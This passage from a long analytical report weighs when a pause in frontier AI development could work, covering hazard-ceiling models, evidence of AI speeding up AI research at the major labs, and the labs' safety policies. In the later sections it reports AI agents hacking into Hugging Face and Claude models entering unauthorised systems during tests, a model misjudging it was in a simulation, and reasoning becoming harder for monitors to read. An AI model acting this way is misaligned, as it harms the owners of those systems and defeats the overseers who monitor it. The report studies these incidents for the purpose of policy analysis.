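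Gan sets the hazard ceiling at 0.0492 a month for the three leading companies combined, which is about a 4.8% chance of catastrophe each month. At full speed the hazard ends at 1.20 a month, 24 times the ceiling. During a pause that moves the computing power used for capability research to safety research, *m* is about 0.186. If all the knowledge stays useful, an immediate pause would have to last ln(24.4) / 0.186, or 17.2 months, which is longer than the 12 months the lead allows.

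An immediate pause would have to be longer if some safety knowledge goes out of date. In one version of the calculation, half of what researchers learn at the start no longer applies by the end, and safety research becomes three times as productive as models improve. The pause would then have to last 35.5 months. Halving *R* roughly doubles the time, and the higher productivity does not help because it comes only after the pause has ended.

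On these assumptions a later pause is more efficient, since researchers learn faster and their knowledge has less time to go out of date. A 12-month pause would be long enough from about month 16. But full-speed development breaks the ceiling in about month 13, so no starting date works. Some dates do work if the regulator accepts a higher ceiling:

| Ceiling (hazard per month) | Chance of catastrophe in a month at the ceiling | Starting dates that work for a 12-month pause |
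|---|---|---|
| 0.0492 | 4.8% | none |
| 0.15 | 14% | months 13.5 to 15.8 |
| 0.30 | 26% | from month 8.5 until the hazard reaches the ceiling |
| 0.50 | 39% | any before month 17.2 |

At a hazard ceiling of 0.15, an immediate pause fails even though nothing dangerous has happened yet, because it would need to last nearly two years to protect the final models. A pause in month 17 fails because the hazard has already passed the ceiling. The objections that a pause is too early and that it is too late could therefore both be right for start dates only a few months apart.

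No sensible regulator would accept a 14% chance of catastrophe every month, though. The AI Futures Project's own example of a limit was 1% a month for each company. The table usefully shows how the dates move, but the ceilings at which a simple pause passes are far too high.

A pause that fails the checks can still be useful. In the version where knowledge goes out of date and research speeds up, an immediate 12-month pause cuts the total chance of catastrophe from 75% to 30%. Waiting until month 9.2, the best starting date, would lower it only three percentage points further, to 27%. If safety knowledge keeps its value and research stays equally productive, pausing immediately is best and leaves a 15% risk.

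A pause that starts very late can do harm. Each month of waiting reduces the risk by roughly *m* × *A* − *w*, where *A* is the total hazard still ahead. Near the end, *A* is small because little of the period remains, and *w* is large because the model in place during the pause is already dangerous. Assuming the usual amount of safety research and knowledge that lasts, pausing after month 15.9 increases the risk.

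An immediate pause can also keep both promises if the developer behaves differently afterwards. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months regardless of the rules. After a year's pause, a company could therefore repeat its original capability research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and give the rest to safety research. Customers would get nothing until month 30. This approach stays within the ceiling if safety research is at least 69% as productive as Gan assumes. At 69%, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no policy can keep both promises.

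The result therefore depends mainly on how productive safety research is. Gan derived that productivity from the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, and its true value could be several times higher or lower. Gan also assumes that the danger ends when the period does and that early knowledge lasts, but drops the second assumption in some calculations.

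Gan's earliest pause begins when AI can already automate software engineering. This "immediate" pause therefore starts when AI is near human level, so the calculation does not show whether pausing before that point would be too early.

### How long one country can wait, or two

In the ceiling calculation, the rival is a fixed 12-month limit. Gan replaces this limit with a rival country that copies the leader and does its own research. If the leader pauses alone in this model, the rival overtakes it after 12.0 months.

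That figure is an assumption more than a discovery. Gan fitted the calculation to the AI Futures Project's estimates that the rival is about six months behind and would need about a year to catch up. The new part is an explanation of why catching up could take twice as long as the original lead. A follower that copies the leader has less and less to copy as it gets closer. If copying gives it *q* times as much progress as its own research when the leader stops, the time to catch up is

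lead × (1 + *q*) × ln(1 + *q*) / *q*

This is twice the lead when *q* is about 3.9, which means the rival gets about 80% of its progress by copying. Gan's full calculation gives 81%. The rival would catch up in 6.0 months if it made all its progress itself, or in 4.4 months if it also had as much computing power as the leader. A country deciding whether to pause alone would need to know how much its rival copies, and nobody has measured that directly.

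A limit adopted by only one country may also make the world less safe. If both countries race at full speed, their combined chance of catastrophe is 80%. If the leader caps its hazard while the rival keeps racing, the chance rises to 97%, because the leader slows down when its models are already dangerous and the rival then catches up with equally dangerous ones. If the leader instead pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, the chance falls to 29%.

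A pause by both countries can last longer, since neither moves ahead while the other waits. But Gan assumes that both keep adding chips, so the longer the pause lasts, the more computing power a country would have if it secretly resumed development. The follower would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen position if it cheated at the start, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two. The visible gap between the countries would stay the same as the pause went on, but the leader would have less time to notice cheating and respond.

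Gan uses a simple game to work out when a pause agreement would break down. Each country gets 2.5 units of value if both pause, and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if the other fails to respond in time. If it is caught in time, both go back to racing and each gets 1.0. A country therefore gains nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time is at least (3.2 − 2.5) / (3.2 − 1.0), or about 32%.

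Reaching 32% in a shorter time takes more intensive monitoring, which costs more. Once the follower could catch up in less than 6.9 months, monitoring would cost each country more than the 1.5 units it gains from the agreement. That happens in month 18.9. Small changes in the assumptions move the date a long way:

| Assumption | Last month in which both countries would keep the agreement |
|---|---|
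| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | no agreement at all |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The countries are level, and a 12-month lead would be decisive | 12.4 |
| The countries are level, and a six-month lead would be decisive | no agreement at all |

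A slower takeoff makes much less difference. When Gan repeated the main results with a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, the date hardly changed. This is probably because the agreement depends on how quickly the follower could reach a frozen position, not on how long the leader would have taken to finish. In the ceiling calculation, too, the slower takeoff changed the direction of only one of the main comparisons. People who expect AI to improve more gradually therefore cannot assume that an agreement would last longer.

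The game's values are its weakest part, because Gan chose them for illustration. With these values, racing is fairly dangerous but survivable. If the risks come from the AI Futures Project's example instead, racing at the start carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A leader that caught its rival cheating would then rather keep waiting than join the race, so its threat to restart would not be believable and nothing would deter cheating. After six months of safety research, a race would be less deadly and the threat would work, but the agreement would hold only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. If full-speed development carried a 25% risk, the countries would gain too little from pausing, and the agreement would last only the first few days.

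The deterrence is also modest, because with a 32% chance of detection in time, about two out of three attempts to cheat would succeed. A government that feared losing everything to a rival would probably want a much higher chance of detection before it signed.

The risk that remains after a joint pause depends on whether the first country to finish development can use its AI to protect everyone from the other country's. If it can, a 24-month joint pause leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If the second country's development stays dangerous until it finishes too, the same pause leaves a 79% chance, almost as high as with racing. Gan treats the optimistic version as the main case but states that it is an assumption.

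The dates are too uncertain to use as forecasts, but the reason the agreement weakens is more reliable. As long as chips accumulate or training methods improve, cheating gets quicker. If both stopped, the time needed to catch up would stay the same, so an agreement that limited chips and research as well as training could last longer. The AI Futures Project's "Plan A" would badly need those extra limits. Under it, the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI had reached the level of top human experts, and restart in 2040. That 60-month pause would be nearly twice as long as the most durable agreement in Gan's examples.

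## Self-improving AI becomes the visible next step, June to September 2026

Gan's calculations begin when AI can automate software engineering, and Bostrom favours a pause once developers have human-level AI. In 2026 the leading companies published figures on how much of their research was done by AI, which gave outsiders some idea of how close those stages were. No company had reached full recursive self-improvement by 30 November. At Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, people still chose what to work on and corrected much of what the models produced. But over the summer many people at these companies came out in favour of slower development, or at least of preparing for it.

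### Anthropic's figures

Anthropic's June paper separates engineering, such as writing code and running computer systems, from research, which means choosing experiments and interpreting the results. Before Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code the company merged into its shared codebase. By May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80%. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024.

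Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the real gain, because it measures lines of code and ignores their quality. Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that AI let them produce about four times as much, and the company thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Thomas Kwa of METR argued in July that, under standard economic assumptions, eight times as much code means an individual researcher gets more than twice as much done.

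Eight times as much code can lead to only about twice as much research output. Suppose a researcher's output depends on code and on everything else, and code has a weight of one third. Eight times as much code then multiplies output by 8<sup>1/3</sup>, which is 2. If the weight were one half, it would multiply output by about 2.8.

A company speeds up less than its engineers do if some of the work stays slow. Anthropic found that people could not review code as fast as Claude wrote it. If AI made 80% of a job go eight times as fast but did not speed up the other 20%, the whole job would go about 3.3 times as fast (1 / (0.2 + 0.8/8)). Even infinitely fast AI could make the whole job go only five times as fast.

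To build its own successor, a model would also have to do the research. Anthropic's tests of this show rapid improvement:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up a program that trains a small model | 3-fold (May 2025) | 52-fold (April 2026) |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks | about 26% (late 2025) | 76% (May 2026) |
| Choosing a better next step than a researcher who had gone off course | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) |

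A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the training program four times as fast, so Claude was far better than people at this task. But Anthropic had set the goal and the scoring method. Copies of Claude judged the results of the other two tests.

The choice of next steps is the most relevant to self-improvement, but the 64% is easy to misread because Anthropic deliberately picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a wrong turn. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, the models did better only about 20% of the time.

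Anthropic also had a group of Claude agents work on whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. Two researchers had closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000. They designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-size models.

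The paper argues that AI rarely advances through brilliant ideas, in reply to people who think judgement is the hard part. Developers mostly make something larger, see what breaks and fix it, and Claude is good at that. This is a fair reason to expect faster progress, but a weaker reason to expect models to work without people. Anthropic admits it is unclear whether current training methods can produce the missing judgement.

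### Running time at OpenAI

In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. An agent is a model that works through a task by itself, for example by writing and running code. Before June, agents had run for less total time than people had worked.

The figure comes to 24.8 hours of running time for each eight-hour human day, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* points out, and it includes agents that other agents started. It measures how long agents ran, not what they achieved, so six hours spent on a failed approach count as much as six hours spent on a discovery, and a slower agent would raise the total.

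OpenAI's data on finished work are more useful. Over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning was only a tiny part of what agents wrote. Researchers were running more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power than in 2025, so agents may not account for all of the increase.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, published in November, reports that the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. The company also asked researchers what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for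 three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or, in a separate question, 30% of its computing power.

OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction. It aims to have an automated researcher, also working under human supervision, by March 2028.

### METR's estimate of the speed-up

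None of these figures measures how much faster the models themselves were improving. METR tried to measure this by working at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from August to October, where it had access to unreleased models' test scores and held about 15 interviews with staff. It concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

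The main published evidence is an index that combines many test scores into one. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models on this index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR also acknowledged that the index covers only tasks that are easy to check and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

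METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up. If the rate of progress has doubled, it would be about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought other factors had mattered a good deal in late 2025.

One rival explanation is a change in the models themselves. In April, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Those models first appeared in 2024, within METR's comparison period, so their arrival can't easily explain a change that began a year later, though improvements to them might explain part of it.

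Outsiders cannot check the 80%, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), saying that explaining the speed-up could show other developers how to go faster. American physicists withheld their measurements in 1940 for a similar reason.

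McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions, including that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training on its own. Staff told METR that AI mostly sped up research by assisting people.

### What a doubling implies

A doubling of progress is much smaller than the eightfold increase in code merged by the company's engineers. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on its assessment, thinks the doubling implies a far larger effect on researchers. Cotra (2026) explains why in three steps in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*.

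Progress comes partly from more chips and partly from better methods. Let *s* be the share that used to come from methods. If the overall rate of progress doubles while chips grow at their old pace, the whole increase has to come from methods, which must improve (1 + *s*) / *s* times as fast as before. That is 3 times if *s* is one half and 2.5 times if it is two thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.

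Developing better methods requires both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays fixed, progress rises with the square root of labour. Doubling progress would then take 4 times as much labour, and tripling it would take 9 times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the pace takes more and more work. Cotra therefore estimates that the necessary increase today is roughly tenfold, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

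The second step matters most. If labour counted for two thirds instead of half, the range would be about 3 to 5, and if it counted for one third, the range would be 8 to 27. Cotra notes that the tenfold figure fits informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered those answers very weak evidence, so they do little to confirm the figure.

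### Google DeepMind's two accounts

In October, Google DeepMind reported that it had seen no significant overall speed-up in its AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ* (2026), the company based this on a survey of 12 senior staff and rated the risk of AI accelerating AI research as low for now. AI wrote more than 75% of its production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing. The share of changes that people handed entirely to an agent rose from 7.5% in April to 11.9% in September.

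AI wrote about as much of the code at Google DeepMind as at Anthropic, but one company found no significant speed-up, while METR found a doubling at the other. The share of code that AI writes is therefore a poor guide to how fast a company is progressing.

Google DeepMind's index of 92 tests had risen by 0.118 points a month since April, about 30% faster than the earlier rate of 0.091. The difference was not statistically significant, so the data were consistent with either no change or a real speed-up. A 30% increase would match the low end of METR's range for Anthropic, so the two findings are closer than they look. Google DeepMind's newest model, Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and investment.

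Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that Gemini models were already helping to create the next Gemini. At the end of November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, told the Financial Times that recursive self-improvement was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

Kavukcuoglu used the term loosely to mean AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. He also said that human oversight would remain essential, according to Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*. AI can help a lot in these ways before it speeds up research as a whole. The laboratory may also have changed in the weeks between the two accounts. Kavukcuoglu gave no measurements, so the October report is better evidence, although a survey of 12 people is weak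 support for a conclusion about a whole company.

### How obvious the step had become

By June 2026, many people foresaw self-improving AI. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) reported that Jack Clark, who co-wrote Anthropic's paper, saw it as the likely next step. The paper is less definite and describes three possible futures: progress stalls, AI does most of the work while people set the direction, or AI builds its successors alone. Anthropic thought it was probably heading for the second.

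Developers knew how to hand over coding and well-defined experiments to AI models, because they were already doing it. They did not know how to train a model to choose research directions as well as their best staff, or whether more of the same training would eventually be enough.

The firm Gladstone AI interviewed staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for an October report, and they expected full self-improvement to begin within 3 to 12 months. The writer Benjamin Todd, quoted in Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, extrapolated from Anthropic's figures and estimated that Claude would be leading the company's research in mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress in the next 12 months, but its view of possible obstacles had changed several times during the assessment.

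Specialists had trouble judging even how much AI was already speeding up progress. Zvi notes that METR's team had not expected a substantial speed-up, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatic acceleration" as roughly a doubling of progress that AI could plausibly explain. In early November the company told investors that it might be about to reach this threshold, while Cotra thought it already had.

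METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A pause meant to start at such a threshold could easily start months late.

The argument that a pause comes too late assumes that people in 2026 knew where AI development was going. They knew this fairly well, but they did not know how fast it was already moving.

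### Opinion inside the companies

In its June paper, Anthropic wrote that it would be good for the world to have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI development. It expected to use that option if other developers at or near the frontier did so too and everyone could verify it. It said it would help build the means of verification, but it did not promise to slow down alone. Fortune (2026) reported that the paper urged an industrywide pause, which went further than what Anthropic wrote.

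The July letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asked the US government to "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" for deliberately slowing automated AI development. The number of signatories rose from 1,224 to 1,386. They included Amodei, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg and Meta AI chief scientist Shengjia Zhao.

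The letter called for action because automated AI research was close. Its signatories reached the opposite conclusion to people who think a pause is pointless once the next step is obvious. But they had to agree only that the tools should exist, and their personal comments show that this left much open.

Leo Gao of OpenAI described a "deadly race" and wanted everyone to slow down together, since nobody would stop alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs Safe Superintelligence, thought the plan would work only internationally and that doing it badly could make things worse. John Schulman of Thinking Machines wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Christian Ryan of Anthropic valued American support as protection for the free world, which is a different aim from slowing every country equally. Some of them might oppose any particular slowdown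 that the tools made possible.

On 6 September, Pachocki (2026) went further in *An Alien Mind*. Based on OpenAI's internal results, he strongly expected progress to continue at its current speed into recursive self-improvement. He believed no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had shared safety standards, and he wanted governments to make international coordination a top priority.

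OpenAI nevertheless directs its research towards self-improvement, because Pachocki thinks this is the only way to stay at the frontier. He accepts the reasoning that a single company that abstains only changes who takes the step. But he does not consider a great acceleration the right choice for researchers collectively, and concludes that companies should coordinate. People who say that a pause comes too late conclude from the same reasoning that companies should carry on.

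Pachocki thinks the best reason to train much smarter models quickly is defence. Powerful, aligned AI could secure important computer systems and protect people against rogue agents. This is a good objection to a pause that only careful companies observe. It has less force against a pause that binds everyone, because the frontier would stop advancing for attackers too. Weaker developers could still catch up to existing models during such a pause, but defenders would already have those models. Pachocki himself says there is a narrow window for using the best available models to tighten security.

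### Amodei's change of mind

Amodei published his own call for slower development six days after Pachocki's essay. In January he had called even a substantial slowdown untenable. He gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, and he feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

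He did not think the people who wanted a pause in 2023 had been right, and he asked what they would have done with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently as agents or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so studying them to make later models safe would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He called today's models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong.

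The comparison with bacteria is too strong. Reinforcement learning from human feedback came from work on models weaker than GPT-4, and developers still use methods like it. Amodei's argument is stronger for newer methods. Researchers now look for bad intentions by reading a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before it answers. Pachocki says advances in reasoning models made this possible. Researchers might not have developed it during a long pause with only GPT-4.

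Amodei also judges the 2023 proposal by only one possible use of a pause. The signatories wanted new regulators, independent audits and tracking of computing power, none of which required a model that could deceive people. Anthropic's own June paper says that earlier systems for verifying arms agreements took decades to build, and that "we don't have that long". Three more years would have helped. But governments could have started this work in 2023 without stopping any training, so the need for more time is a better argument for early preparation than for an early pause.

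Amodei refutes the claim that researchers have nothing left to learn from a pause once the next step is obvious. They still do not know why agents misbehave or how to stop them, and they now have models they can use to study both questions.

Amodei's argument does not show that the pause would work, because others might take the step anyway. In January he thought they would. In September he assumed coordination that would let companies slow down without losing their commercial position and without the United States losing its lead. If they cannot coordinate, his earlier objection still stands, however much researchers could learn during the pause. He explains what a late pause would be for, but relies on the agreements and the law he proposes to settle who would join it.

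Amodei's argument may also support more than the slower pace of training he asks for. If researchers can learn almost endlessly from today's models, developers could stop training stronger ones for a while and study those they have. A possible reason to keep training, given by Pachocki and by Belrose in 2023, is that alignment research is hard to separate from work on capabilities. But that is also a reason to doubt how much researchers would learn from the extra time if the models stayed the same.

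Waiting also makes the research harder. Pachocki reports that chains of thought are becoming less reliable as evidence of what a model is doing, because models are getting better at controlling their reasoning and can do more without writing it down. Their reasoning is also increasingly mixed with messages to people and other agents. Developers have to supervise those messages, and this supervision could teach models to hide things. A pause would then be most informative while models are capable enough to misbehave in revealing ways and researchers can still read their reasoning. Both conditions held to some degree in September 2026, but the reasoning was becoming harder to read.

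## Pauses the laboratories promised and pauses they took, 2023 to 2026

A company that cannot tell when its models will become dangerous can still promise to stop when they do. From 2023 on, several developers made such promises in published safety policies, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In principle, this solves the problem of when to pause, because a company doesn't have to stop early, when there is little to study, but still commits itself before stopping becomes expensive. By late 2026, Anthropic had loosened its promise and OpenAI was rewriting its own, yet both had paused some of their work.

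### How a conditional promise works

A policy of this kind names a dangerous ability, and the company tests new models for it. If a model has the ability, the company needs specified safeguards. If the safeguards are not ready, it stops developing or releasing the model until they are.

Anthropic based its early policy on the safety levels of American biological laboratories, according to Infobae's *El dilema de Anthropic* (2025). A level 2 model could describe how to make a biological weapon, but no more reliably or fully than an internet search. A level 3 model could give real help to someone with basic technical knowledge. Once a model reached level 3, Anthropic had to protect its code better and block dangerous answers. If it could not do this immediately, it had to take a temporary measure, such as weakening the model or postponing the launch.

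In February 2025, Anthropic's safety staff warned Dario Amodei that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was almost ready for launch, might help people make biological weapons. Competitors were about to release their own models, and Amodei was closing a funding round that valued the company at more than $61 billion. He held the launch back anyway, a decision he called painful. After almost a week of tests, the staff concluded that the model was less capable than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a delay of only days.

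In 2023, supporters of these policies saw two political advantages in them. People who thought dangerous AI was far off would not agree to an immediate pause, but they could agree that a company should stop if a model proved to have a particular dangerous ability. So could people who expected safety research to keep up, or who mainly wanted to stay ahead of China. The policies would also let companies try out rules that governments could later make law.

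Some supporters of conditional promises would have preferred an immediate worldwide pause that covered training, chips and research on methods. They promoted the promises partly because they feared getting a half-measure instead, such as a ban in one country or a ban on large training runs that let chips and methods accumulate.

One objection was that governments might treat the companies' promises as sufficient and write no stricter rules. Supporters answered that laws would still be necessary and should treat the promises as a minimum. A harder problem is that some supporters also thought models only modestly larger than those of 2023 might be catastrophically dangerous, and that adequate information security could take years to build. If they were right, a promise to stop until the safeguards are ready could mean stopping for years, and it is hard to see why a company with competitors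 would keep it.

### How definite the promises were

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the policies of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and Cohere lowest, with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the best score among the 12 on every criterion would have reached 54%.

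The totals are low partly because the standard comes from industries with decades of practice, so the findings about pausing are more informative. Most companies used phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major decisions such as stopping development, and did not make clear who would make the final decision or who could veto it. All 12 scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Several judged their own risk relative to their competitors', which would let the industry lower its standards together.

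Most companies scored near zero on committing to look for previously unknown risks. Their safeguards against loss of control, the danger that matters most for AI that builds its own successor, were also badly underdeveloped, and the companies typically described research directions instead. A promise to stop unless "research on alignment" is finished has no definite trigger, because a company cannot check that in the way it can check whether it has encrypted a model's weights.

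Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clearly explaining why. A California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own policy, but that sum is trivial for a frontier company, and it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law may also encourage companies to write vague policies, since these are harder to violate.

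### Anthropic's revised promise

By 2026 Anthropic had replaced the old rule with a more conditional one. *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm in corporate* quotes an appendix to version 3 of Anthropic's policy, under which the company would delay development and deployment "as needed" if it were in the lead. The delay would last until Anthropic had a "strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained" or had used up its lead.

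Zvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, called this the end of Anthropic's experiment in restricting itself. He wrote that "there are no commitments, only statements of intent", though he acknowledged that the company had always reserved the right to change the policy. He regretted this because, by Anthropic's account, treating the earlier commitments as hard to break had been good for safety.

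Anthropic's reason for making a pause depend on others, given in its June paper, is that a single laboratory's pause mostly changes who leads. Another defence is that the policies were never supposed to be unbreakable. If they were meant to try out practices for later laws, they could do so even while companies kept revising them.

The clause about the lead means that Anthropic would pause only until a competitor caught up. If the necessary safety work took six months and Anthropic were two months ahead, it would stop for two months and then resume with a third of the work done. If it were level with a competitor, the clause would give it no reason to stop, and the same would be true of the competitor if it had adopted the same rule. The promise therefore binds a company only when it is clearly ahead. It resembles the pause that Nick Bostrom prefers, in which a leader gives up some of its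 own lead. It has a definite end, but that end depends on how fast a rival moves, not on whether the safety work is finished.

The same essay describes a scenario in which Anthropic has a two-month lead and discovers that a new model is too dangerous under its policy. The company loses perhaps $2 billion in market value every day it waits, so it probably tries the cheapest technical fixes before it stops any training. That response is a guess about a fictional case, but the financial incentive to put off a pause is real.

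Tech Trenches' *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that Anthropic published its June paper, which made a conditional offer to pause, three days after filing to sell shares to the public. A company about to list its shares has more to lose from an unconditional promise to stop, though the timing doesn't show that investors influenced the paper.

### OpenAI, August 2026

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra, a model it had not yet released, might have reached the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its Preparedness Framework. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the framework committed the company to pausing model development at that level while it worked out further safeguards.

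OpenAI may have crossed the line earlier. In July its agents broke into Hugging Face, working on their own over a weekend and combining several previously unknown software flaws. One expert later told Fortune, in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026), that on a plain reading the agents already met the definition. But the definition required a model to find such flaws "of all severity levels", which left room for dispute, and OpenAI did not directly say whether its agents had met it. People could not agree whether a model had reached the threshold, even for an ability as easy to observe as hacking.

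OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the Hugging Face attack and the finding about Astra as reasons for slowing down. For two weeks the company stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for success through trial and error, on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. Many other jobs that used Astra remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems.

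Smaller training runs and tests continued. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products". OpenAI's pause was narrower than the pause in model development that Fortune described.

OpenAI used the time to isolate its research systems from the internet and from one another, and to monitor its models more closely. Detectors now inspect a model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. The company aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert is among the most serious, staff are supposed to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it covers. OpenAI said the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research"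 but gave no total.

Outsiders could check very little of this. The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, citing The Guardian, reported that OpenAI would not say when the slowdown had begun or when normal work would resume. Later news reports placed the two-week pause in different months.

Astra was on sale by 11 September, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had judged at most five weeks earlier that the model might be critically dangerous. Astra was so popular that the company temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan to save computing power. The new safeguards may have justified the launch, but OpenAI made that judgment itself and wanted to sell the model.

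OpenAI announced the slowdown and a rewrite of its framework at the same time. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported OpenAI's explanation that most of the document dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical. This is a reasonable reason to revise it. The old framework paid less attention to what a model might do during training, and the August measures were stricter about this. But a company that rewrites its threshold just after a model may have reached it also removes the standard others could have used to judge its response.

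Anthropic's promises became more loosely worded as the dangerous step approached, and Stelling and colleagues had seen the same thing elsewhere in 2025. Yet the companies stopped more work in 2026 than in any earlier year. The explanation may be that companies have more reason to stop sometimes as the danger becomes easier to see, but also want to keep that decision to themselves as they lose more by stopping. This is a guess based on only two companies.

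### A pause that outsiders learned of afterwards

Anthropic also slowed some of its work that summer. On 14 August it said that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its risk report. But on 1 September it disclosed that it had paused part of its training, as Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported.

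Incidents disclosed in July led Anthropic to pause some of its work. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models had gained access to systems they were not supposed to enter. Anthropic stopped external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own, and halted the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. Most training had resumed by September, but some high-risk exercises were still waiting for a manual review or better monitoring. The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its previous work.

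Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had found a pattern of "motivated reasoning" in its model Mythos 5. The model kept assuming it was in a simulation after seeing evidence that it was on the live internet. Like OpenAI, Anthropic traced part of the problem to its reinforcement learning exercises, so stopping those exercises made more sense than stopping pretraining.

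Neither company had to stop a whole model to do this, and competitors could not have told from outside that either had stopped anything. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the changes were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" rather than ad hoc decisions.

### OpenAI, September 2026

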